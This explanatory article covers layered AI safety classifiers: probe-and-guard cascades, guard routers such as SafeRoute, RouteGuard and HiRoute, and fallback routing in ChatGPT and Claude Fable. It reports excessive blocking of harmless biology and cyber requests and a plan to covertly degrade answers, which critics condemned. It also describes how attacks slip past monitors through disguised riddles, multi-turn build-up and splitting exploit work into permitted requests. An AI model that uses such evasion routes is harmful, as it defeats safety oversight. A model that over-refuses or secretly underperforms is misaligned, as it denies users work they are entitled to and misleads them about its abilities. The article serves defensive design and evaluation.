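Once the second stage has run, Anthropic's weapons safeguard doesn't discard the probe's score. It adds the two logits in fixed proportions:

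final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × guard model logit.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, which is fairly suspicious. The final logit is −0.25 if the guard model gives −3, and 1.55 if it gives 1. The guard model can lower the score a lot, but it has to be more confident than the probe to change the score's sign.

This works because the probe and the guard model make different mistakes. On the attack data, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had a weaker rank correlation with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two external classifiers, and it took less compute. The mistakes probably differ because the probe uses the main model's own processing of the request, while the external classifiers are separate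 models that start from the text.

Anthropic's safeguard combines the probe's score with the second classifier's only on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe-first cascade could stop more of the attacks in their data than running the Haiku-based classifier on everything, with about a hundredth of the compute. The gain from combining the scores evidently outweighed the loss from the probe's misses, at least for the kinds of attacks in that data.

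### OpenAI's topic classifier

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade for biological risks has a simpler task. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated additional safeguards under its rules. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. This classifier doesn't have to judge whether anyone means harm. If the content is related to biology, a reasoning monitor that uses more compute examines the exchange.

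A small model can identify the topic of a question more easily than the intent behind it. It will struggle to tell a student's question about a virus from a terrorist's, but it can easily recognise that both are about a virus. A topic classifier can therefore reach high routing recall with little training on attacks, and it doesn't need retraining whenever someone finds a new way to make a dangerous question sound innocent.

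Screening by topic raises the escalation rate, because every harmless question about the topic goes to the expensive monitor. If 3% of a service's traffic concerns biology, a perfect topic classifier escalates 3%, however little of it is dangerous. That may be acceptable for biology, but the rate could be much higher for cybersecurity, because ordinary programming is common and closely related to it. A topic classifier that included all programming would hardly reduce the use of the expensive monitor on a coding assistant, while one restricted to security would have to count some ordinary software work as security and exclude the rest.

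A topic classifier also fails if the attacker hides the subject. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, a riddle about winter, sun and sea replaces a question about making an acid. The riddle contains little obvious chemistry, so a classifier that reads only the request could well label it as literature. A classifier that also reads the reply has another chance to detect the subject, unless the reply is disguised too.

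Probes may work better here, since the main model has to interpret the riddle to answer it, and its activations could reflect the meaning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher. A cipher is a narrow kind of disguise, so the advantage may not extend to metaphors and stories.

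### Consulting a language model only when the probe is unsure

Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind researchers studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The cascade they tested has two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower threshold goes through, and one that scores above the upper threshold is flagged at once. Only requests in between go to a second language model, which judges them using written instructions.

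The best results came from consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests. The combined error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Consulting Flash on more than about 8% of requests made the results worse, which means Flash did worse than the probe on the additional requests.

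In measuring error, the researchers gave a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to disturb ordinary users. They gave a false positive on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half the weight of a miss. These weights suit a probe that blocks requests by itself, but they allow too many misses for a first stage that only sends requests on to another check. For that stage, Anthropic's choice of a threshold that catches nearly all known attacks works better.

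Long inputs were the hardest problem for simple probes. The traditional linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. In the tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts full of code.

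Using the highest score of any token solves this but causes more false alarms, because a prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to trigger one. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The version the researchers selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

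| Type of attack | Missed by averaging probe | Missed by selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in a long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Conversations that turn harmful gradually remained hard for the probes to detect, even though the probes had trained on some. The selected probe missed about twice as many of these as Flash did, and about twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Part of Flash's advantage on gradual attacks comes from flagging more in general. It wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless conversations designed to resemble these attacks, while the probe wrongly flagged 11%.

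A second check would be most valuable on these attacks, but a cascade runs one only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. Some of the missed attacks would have scored in that range and gone to Flash. Any that scored below the lower threshold would have passed without a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also acknowledges that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

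### Which errors can the second stage correct?

The designs differ in what the first stage reads and what it looks for, two things that are easy to confuse. Fable 5.1's cyber probe reads activations, as the weapons probe does, but it looks for something closer to what OpenAI's topic classifier looks for.

| Safeguard | First stage reads | It looks for | Second stage runs if | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
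| Claude Fable 5.1, cyber | Activations | Anything related to cybersecurity | The probe flags the traffic | Probe and guard model combined |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Activations, throughout the reply | Harmful exchanges about weapons | The score passes one threshold | Probe and guard model combined |
| OpenAI, biology | Content | Anything related to biology | The topic matches | Reasoning monitor |
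| Gemini study, cyber | Activations on the user's input | Requests for cyberattacks | The score falls between two thresholds | Probe at the extremes, language model in between |

In the Anthropic and OpenAI designs, the second stage can only correct false positives from the first. Google DeepMind's version can't correct all of them, because a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold never reaches the second stage. This avoids running the language model on the clearest attacks, but those are so rare in ordinary traffic that the saving is probably small. An operator who cares about innocent users would do better to send requests above the threshold to the language model too.

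A first stage that also checks the reply as the model writes it can catch attacks that a check of the input alone would miss. If the weapons probe passes a disguised question, it may still escalate the exchange fifty tokens into the answer, when the reply begins to show what the question meant. The Gemini study examined only inputs, so its probe had to catch an attack before the model answered.

Some attacks get past both stages even when neither makes a mistake. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The safeguard blocked requests that stated this aim. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into small defensive or educational requests, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. Anthropic's policy allows each of these requests, so a more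 accurate guard model would not have stopped any of the ten sessions. Six of them led to no working attack. In the other four, the testers produced one only by using a second, weaker model for the decisive steps, and Anthropic expects such models to produce comparable results on their own.

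## How does a router choose among several guard models?

In the cascades above, a single guard model judges everything the first stage escalates. An operator may instead have several guard models, either because a small one is cheaper to run than a large one or because each specialises in a different kind of harm. A router then picks a guard model for each input, and some routers can also decide that an input needs none.

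### A small guard for easy inputs, a large one for hard inputs

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained a router to choose between two guard models from Meta, Llama-Guard-3-1B and the roughly eight times larger Llama-Guard-3-8B. They ran both guards on prompts and responses that already had correct labels, and gave each example a second label, t, for the router to learn:

t = 1 if the large guard is right and the small guard is wrong; otherwise t = 0.

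In one example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the model suggests a closet or a dumpster. The small guard classifies this as harmful and the large guard correctly labels it safe, so t is 1. When both guards are right or both are wrong, t is 0 because running the large guard would only waste computation. t is also 0 when only the small guard is right, though in that case the large guard would do more harm by replacing a correct verdict with a wrong one. This setup is an instance of learning to defer, in which the large guard is the expert.

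The router is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard's final-layer activations at the last token, which the small guard also uses for its verdict. The small guard therefore runs on every input, and the router adds very little computation. If the router's score passes a threshold, the large guard also runs, and its verdict replaces the small guard's. When Lee and colleagues used features from a separate text encoder instead, the router badly overfitted its training data. The small guard's activations evidently carry information about when it is likely to be wrong.

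Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between the labels and the router's scores f, averaged over n examples:

L = −(1/n) Σ [t log f + (1 − t) log(1 − f)].

When t is 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Examples with t = 1 are rare, so Lee and colleagues added seven paraphrases of each example and balanced the two labels in each training batch. The loss treats all examples with t = 0 alike, so it has no extra penalty for sending the large guard an input that only the small guard gets right.

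### What did SafeRoute gain?

Lee and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful). On the test set of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses, the small guard scored 0.6702 and the large one 0.7054. An oracle router, which always makes the best choice, would score 0.8101 while using the large guard's verdict on only 5.09% of the pairs. SafeRoute scored 0.734, which is better than either guard but less than halfway from the small guard's score to the oracle's.

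SafeRoute sent at most about 14% of pairs to the large guard. Lee and colleagues show the share only on a graph, but this limit can be calculated from the router's F1 of 0.5434 at picking out the 5.09% of pairs on which the large guard helps. The share would be that high only if the router found all of those pairs.

Approximate counts can be calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, which come from runs in which the small guard's F1 was slightly lower, at 0.664.

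| Arrangement | Harmful pairs caught, of 282 | Harmless pairs flagged, of 1,407 | Running time (small guard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 184 | 88 | 1 |
| Large guard alone | 176 | 41 | 4.4 |
| SafeRoute | 181 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Oracle | 207 | 22 | 5.3 |

Nearly all of SafeRoute's gain comes from fewer false positives. It flags 58 fewer harmless pairs than the small guard, close to the oracle's reduction of 66, but it also catches about three fewer harmful ones. The large guard misses more harmful pairs than the small one, so each unnecessary escalation risks losing a correct detection. The oracle's running time is high because it must run both guards to determine which is right.

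The two guards also share many of their misses. Both miss the same 75 harmful pairs, so even the oracle lets those through. If the misses were independent, about 37 pairs would get past both guards.

A larger guard is not always better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Llama-Guard-3-1B was 59.9% accurate on the test prompts, while the 8B version was 48.4% accurate. SafeRoute improved recall more when Lee and colleagues replaced the large guard with IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B, which catches more harm. Recall on the same WildGuardMix pairs then rose from 65% to 69%. On WildGuardMix prompts without responses, recall rose from 69% to 82%, and precision also improved.

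A simpler rule would run the large guard whenever the small one is unsure. Lee and colleagues tested this by running the large guard when the small one was less than about 89% confident in its verdict. On WildGuardMix pairs, the rule's routing F1 was 0.29, compared with SafeRoute's 0.54, because the small guard's confidence doesn't show whether the large one would do better. SafeRoute also did better on four of the other five test sets. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, made the simple rule worse. With scaling, the rule sent so many WildGuardMix pairs to the large guard that the system took longer than the large guard alone.

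Other designs still use the small guard's uncertainty. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* corrects the confidence scores in several ways before deferring and evaluates 18 guard models from four families. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard in two sizes, where the larger can recheck cases the smaller is uncertain about.

Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much routing errors can cost:

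SafeRoute's expected loss ≤ the oracle's expected loss + M√P.

P is the probability that the router and the oracle choose differently, and M measures how far apart the two guards' losses typically are. Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the router's errors to a quarter. The bound compares SafeRoute only with the best choice between these two guards, and newer guards can outperform the pair. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.44% on WildGuardMix prompts for a single guard, CoLaGuard-8B. SafeRoute with Granite scored 84.8%. CoLaGuard had the advantage of training on data from the same source as these prompts, but an operator with old guards may still gain more from replacing them than from routing between them.

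### One guard for each kind of threat

A single guard model has to learn rules that have little in common. An agent that deletes someone's email without permission has done something unsafe, even if nothing in the conversation is hateful or violent. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RouteGuard, which divides the work among five small guard models, called experts. They cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. The router can choose one expert, several or none (the null route).

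Mo and colleagues adapted four earlier routers for comparison. These output six values, one for each domain and one for the null route:

(agent, cyber, harm, non-violent, social, null).

The target for a harmless input is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). In one harmful example, an agent gives someone permanent access to a smart lock because a calendar entry it read contained an instruction to do so. This is an agent failure, a cybersecurity problem and an unauthorised act, so the target is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). RouteGuard's own router is a language model that outputs the set of domains as text. It might output {agent, cyber} for an attack in two domains, and it outputs {} for the null route.

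Each expert the router chooses lists the violations it finds, and the system combines the lists. If the router outputs {} (the null route), no expert runs and the system reports that the input is safe. Better experts therefore can't catch a harmful input that the router sends to the null route.

The system can also miss a violation if the router chooses the wrong expert. Mo and colleagues trained each expert to report nothing when a violation belongs entirely to another domain. If the router sends a cyberattack only to the social-risks expert, that expert should therefore report no violation, and the system will classify the attack as safe.

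A router can instead reject any input that fits none of its experts. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) studies routers of this kind, which turn away inputs outside the supported subjects before any other tool runs. Such a router refuses harmful inputs it can't place, but it also refuses innocent questions on unexpected subjects, so it suits a company's billing assistant better than a general chatbot.

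### Does RouteGuard beat a single guard?

Mo and colleagues assembled 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and relabelled them using 15 categories of harm. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 conversations, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. About half of the conversations are unsafe, and 35% of the unsafe ones fall into more than one category. The researchers held out two datasets to test performance on unfamiliar sources and used 80% of the remaining conversations for training and 20% for testing.

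The table compares RouteGuard, using its largest router, with two single guards and two of the adapted routers. Mo and colleagues trained all of them on the same data, and the adapted routers use RouteGuard's experts.

| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1 on unsafe inputs, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1 on unsafe inputs, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B alone | 89.0% | 91.3% | 81.5% | 36.9% |
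| LlamaGuard3-8B alone | 88.2% | 90.5% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 91.5% | 87.1% | 66.3% |
| GraphRouter with the same experts | 80.1% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 54.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour router with the same experts | 71.3% | 71.5% | 79.5% | 29.5% |

RouteGuard is barely better than a good single guard at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones when they come from familiar sources. Its clearest advantage is naming the type of harm in conversations from new sources, where its F1 across all category labels was 53.0%, compared with 46.4% for LlamaGuard3-8B. That advantage helps an operator who handles self-harm differently from fraud, but adds little for one who only wants to block harmful requests.

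The last three rows use the same five experts, but accuracy on familiar sources ranges from 71% to 89% depending on the router. Mo and colleagues don't report how many harmful inputs each router put on the null route, so their results don't show how many errors came from those misses, from choosing the wrong expert, or from mistakes by the right one. When they tested the experts on their own domains, the agent-safety expert had an F1 of 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for a single guard of the same size, but the non-violent misconduct expert did slightly worse than the single guard.

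RouteGuard's savings in computation are doubtful. Each expert has 0.6 billion parameters, so all five together have 3 billion, while the better routers have 4 or 8 billion and run on every input. Judging by size alone, running all five experts on every input would take less computation than running the 4-billion-parameter router. That would remove the null route, though the experts' false positives would add up. Mo and colleagues don't report testing this arrangement.

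RouteGuard is easier to update, which is the stronger argument for it. When a new threat appears, developers can train one new expert and leave the others alone. They still have to retrain the router, for which Mo and colleagues used 20% of the data from all domains. Until the router learns to recognise the new threat, it may never send those inputs to the new expert.

### When the easy route has no safety prompt

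*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses routing to protect an answering model without a separate guard model. It adds safety prompts to requests that look risky. These prompts are sets of numbers rather than readable sentences, tuned during training to steer the model towards safe replies. All risky requests share one prompt, and four others cover cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence.

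The router reads the answering model's final-layer activations and estimates p_safe, the probability that the request is safe. The operator sets a threshold τ, and the rule is:

- if p_safe > τ, the model answers with no safety prompt;
- if p_safe ≤ τ, the model answers with the shared prompt and a mixture of the specialised ones.

A higher threshold, τ, makes HiRoute more cautious. A request whose estimated probability of being safe (p_safe) is 0.92 skips the safety prompts when τ is 0.90 but gets them when τ is 0.95. Raising a threshold on a harm score has the opposite effect and makes a router less cautious. Since the probabilities of safe and risky add up to 1, HiRoute's default τ of 0.95 means that any request with an estimated risk of at least 5% gets the safety prompts.

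Chen and colleagues measured how the threshold affects the safety and usefulness of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They defined safety as the share of replies to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench that gave no real help with the harmful aim. They measured usefulness with the maths word problems in GSM8K.

| Threshold τ | Correct answers on GSM8K | Safe replies on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
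| 0.50 | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.70 | 50.0% | 88.5% |
| 0.80 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.90 | 48.5% | 93.5% |
| 0.95 | 48.0% | 95.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 increased safety by 13 points and reduced maths accuracy by 2.5 points, which is consistent with the formula. The drop in maths accuracy suggests that the router sends some harmless problems through the safety prompts, since the unmodified model answers any problem that skips them.

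At the default threshold, HiRoute wrongly refused 2.5% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 1.2% for Mistral alone and 40.5% for a competing method that applies one defensive prompt to everything. HiRoute's average safety across three sets of harmful requests was slightly higher than the competing method's, at 93.2% against 91.5%. A language model judged the safety of the replies, and the researchers checked only 20 by hand, so the small difference in safety is less convincing than the large difference in refusals.

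If a router wrongly lets a harmful request skip the safety prompts, the only protection left is the original model's own training. Without HiRoute, Vicuna-7B replied safely to 91.8% of harmful requests on average, Mistral to 53.2% and Zephyr-7B to only 40.2%, so the same routing error is much more dangerous with Zephyr than with Vicuna.

Choosing the wrong specialised prompt matters less because the shared prompt still applies. With only the specialised prompts, Mistral's average safety was 69.8% when the router chose the mixture and 65.2% when all four had equal weight. Adding the shared prompt raised average safety to 93.2%. RouteGuard has no equivalent of the shared prompt, so an attack that its router sends to the wrong expert can get through unexamined.

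### Which routing errors do the papers report?

| System | What routing can save | What a harmful input on the cheapest route meets | Routing errors reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRoute | Runs of the large guard | The small guard | Yes, as routing F1 |
| RouteGuard | Runs of the experts, and retraining when threats change | No expert | No |
| HiRoute | Usefulness on harmless requests | The answering model without safety prompts | Yes, including recall on harmful requests |

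SafeRoute tolerates routing mistakes best because every input gets at least one verdict. Its routing F1 is separate from the guards' own scores, but it combines two kinds of hard case, harmless inputs that the small guard wrongly flags and harmful inputs that it misses. On WildGuardMix, most of the inputs the oracle corrected were harmless. A router could therefore have a respectable routing F1 while finding few of the harmful inputs that need the large guard.

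HiRoute's recall figures are closer to what an operator needs. On held-out data, its routers recognised 85.5% of harmful requests with Mistral, 89.5% with Vicuna and 80.3% with Zephyr. But Chen and colleagues don't say which threshold they used, and the figures probably don't describe HiRoute at its default setting. If 19.7% of harmful requests skipped the safety prompts on Zephyr, and the model answered 59.8% of those unsafely, about 12% of replies to harmful requests would be unsafe from this cause alone. The measured total was 5.2%. Either the router catches more at the default threshold and on the benchmarks used to measure that total, or Zephyr tends to refuse the requests the router misses.

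RouteGuard could make its routing errors less harmful by borrowing from SafeRoute and running a small general guard on the null route. Mo and colleagues' own single guard with 0.6 billion parameters was 87.4% accurate on familiar sources, so a guard this small might catch many of the harmful inputs that the router now sends to no expert. It would catch fewer if it tends to miss the same inputs as the router.

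## Why send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it?

When a guard model or probe flags a request, the simplest response is to refuse it, but then every false positive leaves an innocent user without an answer. Sending the request to a fallback model instead avoids this.

OpenAI and Anthropic both send some requests in their main products to another model, but with opposite aims. ChatGPT's safety routing, which OpenAI began testing in September 2025, sends emotionally sensitive messages to a model that OpenAI expects to handle them better. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sends requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology to a less capable model, so that people can't use Fable's full ability for them.

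### When is a fallback better than a refusal?

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This also affects how cautious an operator can afford to be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If it is, the strong model's answer does harm L and the weaker model's answer does a smaller harm L′. If the request is innocent, a refusal costs the user W and a weaker answer costs a smaller amount W′. Leaving out the cost of computation, the expected losses are:

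- pL if the strong model answers;
- pL′ + (1 − p)W′ if the weaker model answers;
- (1 − p)W if the system refuses.

With illustrative values of L = 100,000, L′ = 5,000, W = 10 and W′ = 1, an operator who can only answer or refuse should refuse once p passes about 1 in 10,000. An operator with a fallback should switch models once p passes about 1 in 95,000, and refuse only above about 1 in 560. An operator with a fallback can therefore justify acting on requests that are roughly a tenth as likely to be harmful, and can answer many requests that would otherwise be refused. The fallback loses its value if the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the strong one, or if its answers help an innocent user little more than a refusal would.

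By contrast, when ChatGPT reroutes a conversation with someone in distress, the new model has to respond better than the one the person was using. Refusing to talk to them could itself do harm, and a less knowledgeable model wouldn't obviously help.

### Where does ChatGPT send sensitive messages?

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that when its system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they spend longer working through the context before they answer. In its tests, they also followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

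When testing began later that month, many paying subscribers were angry that a model they hadn't chosen was answering them. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off and had little indication of when it happened. One complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

The routing also seemed to extend well beyond emergencies. The Decoder described a user's technical review in which harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the model's persona or awareness went there too. One user's tests can't establish a false positive rate, but OpenAI's own description of the routing also broadened. The September announcement gave acute distress as its example, while OpenAI's Nick Turley later referred to "sensitive and emotional topics".

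In a reply to the complaints that Willison reproduced, Turley said the system routed each message separately and switched models only temporarily. A message about a bereavement might go to the safety model, and the next one, about dinner, might return to the model the user had picked. This limits the effect of a false positive to a single reply, though the tone may change abruptly mid-conversation. Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which is little help to a user who has no reason to suspect a switch.

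On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed the router to send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, if the user had selected automatic mode or any non-reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise and respond to distress, and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

Later that month, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the updated default model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new tests focused on cases the existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

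Improving the default model made the router less important. Before the update, only a reasoning model responded well to distress, so a person whose distress the router missed got a worse response. After the update, anyone using GPT-5 Instant got the better response whether or not the router detected their distress. The router still mattered for people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o, but OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026.

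OpenAI has since put more of this work into the answering model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up gradually. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes about worrying earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only where there is a serious safety concern.

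In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, these changes raised the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the model still gave unsafe responses.

Even so, OpenAI still reserves the right to switch models for safety.

### How does Fable's fallback work?

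At launch, Fable 5's classifiers visibly sent three kinds of request to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. When the classifiers catch a request, an attacker gets little that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a safeguard flags a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 in the apps, the system runs the request again on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The switch back may not last, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the safeguard again.

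A user can turn off automatic switching, but Fable still won't answer the flagged request. The conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to a less capable model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

By default, Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request and gives a reason, and developers have to opt in to the fallback. This avoids silently changing the model inside someone else's software, but a long task may stop if the developer hasn't planned for a block.

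| | ChatGPT safety routing (2025) | Claude Fable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Signs of distress, and other sensitive or emotional topics | Risky subjects such as cyberattacks and dual-use biology |
| Replacement | At first a reasoning model, then GPT-5 Instant | A less capable Opus model |
| How long it lasts | One message at a time | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
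| What the user learns | The model's name, if the user asks | A notice and a label |
| Can the user turn it off? | No | Yes, but Fable still won't answer the flagged request |

### How many harmless requests did Fable turn away?

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure counts sessions of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often fallbacks affect people who work in the restricted subjects. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked, so most biology questions were meant to trigger a fallback.

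Independent testers also found that fallbacks and refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The false positives included requests from people trying to interpret lab results, understand their symptoms or learn biology for a course. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the excessive blocking had become a running joke. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

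Some of these errors must have been hard for users to understand, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder could lose access to Fable because one document discusses a virus.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad safeguard. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Harmful and beneficial biology are also hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A sophisticated attacker can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

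In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the safeguard. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

If the requests stayed the same, Anthropic now lets Fable answer at least 85 of every 100 that previously fell back to another model, so a better classifier made most of the earlier blocking unnecessary. The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier also has a safety margin, so by design it blocks some requests that are very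 likely harmless.

It is less clear how much protection Anthropic gave up. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it announced no miss rate to compare with the 85% fall. *Made with Fable 5.1* later describes the improvement more narrowly, applying the same 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is the accurate one, the fall across all biology requests could be smaller.

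Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, so a false positive probably harms the user less than it did at launch. Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguard with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. People using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 still hands over to another model several tasks that defenders also perform, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and searching compiled programs for flaws.

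### What does the fallback cost in performance?

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so we can compare their scores to estimate how much Fable's stricter safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out programming tasks as an agent, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap of 5.1 percentage points equals about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos completed.

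When Fable's safeguards intervened in this test, Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 the biology tasks. If interventions account for the whole gap, they must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks, and more if Opus completed some of them. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. The loss for an ordinary user could be much smaller or larger, depending on how often their work involves a restricted subject.

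The gap would also have been wider if a fallback had counted as a failure. Anthropic scored interventions as zero on OSWorld 2.0, another test, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set suits someone choosing a service, since it measures what users receive. The second is closer to what a developer gets without setting up a fallback.

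### Must users know which model answered?

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, which worked differently from the others. It targeted the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models, including work such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

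This safeguard involved no fallback and no notice. As the original system card put it, in a passage that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, the measures would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less capably than it could. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that shift the model's activations towards some behaviour;
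- fine-tuning a small number of weights, so that the model performs worse on these tasks.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes the company's estimate that most of that traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

There was an outcry despite the small numbers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

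Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on diseases such as cancer. A visible notice addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's or Neyshabur's objections.

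The case against secretly weakening answers is strong even if the restriction is justified. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it may spend weeks on bad code or abandon a good idea because it appeared not to work. Anyone comparing models would also report Fable's reduced performance as its real performance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would prevent academic research.

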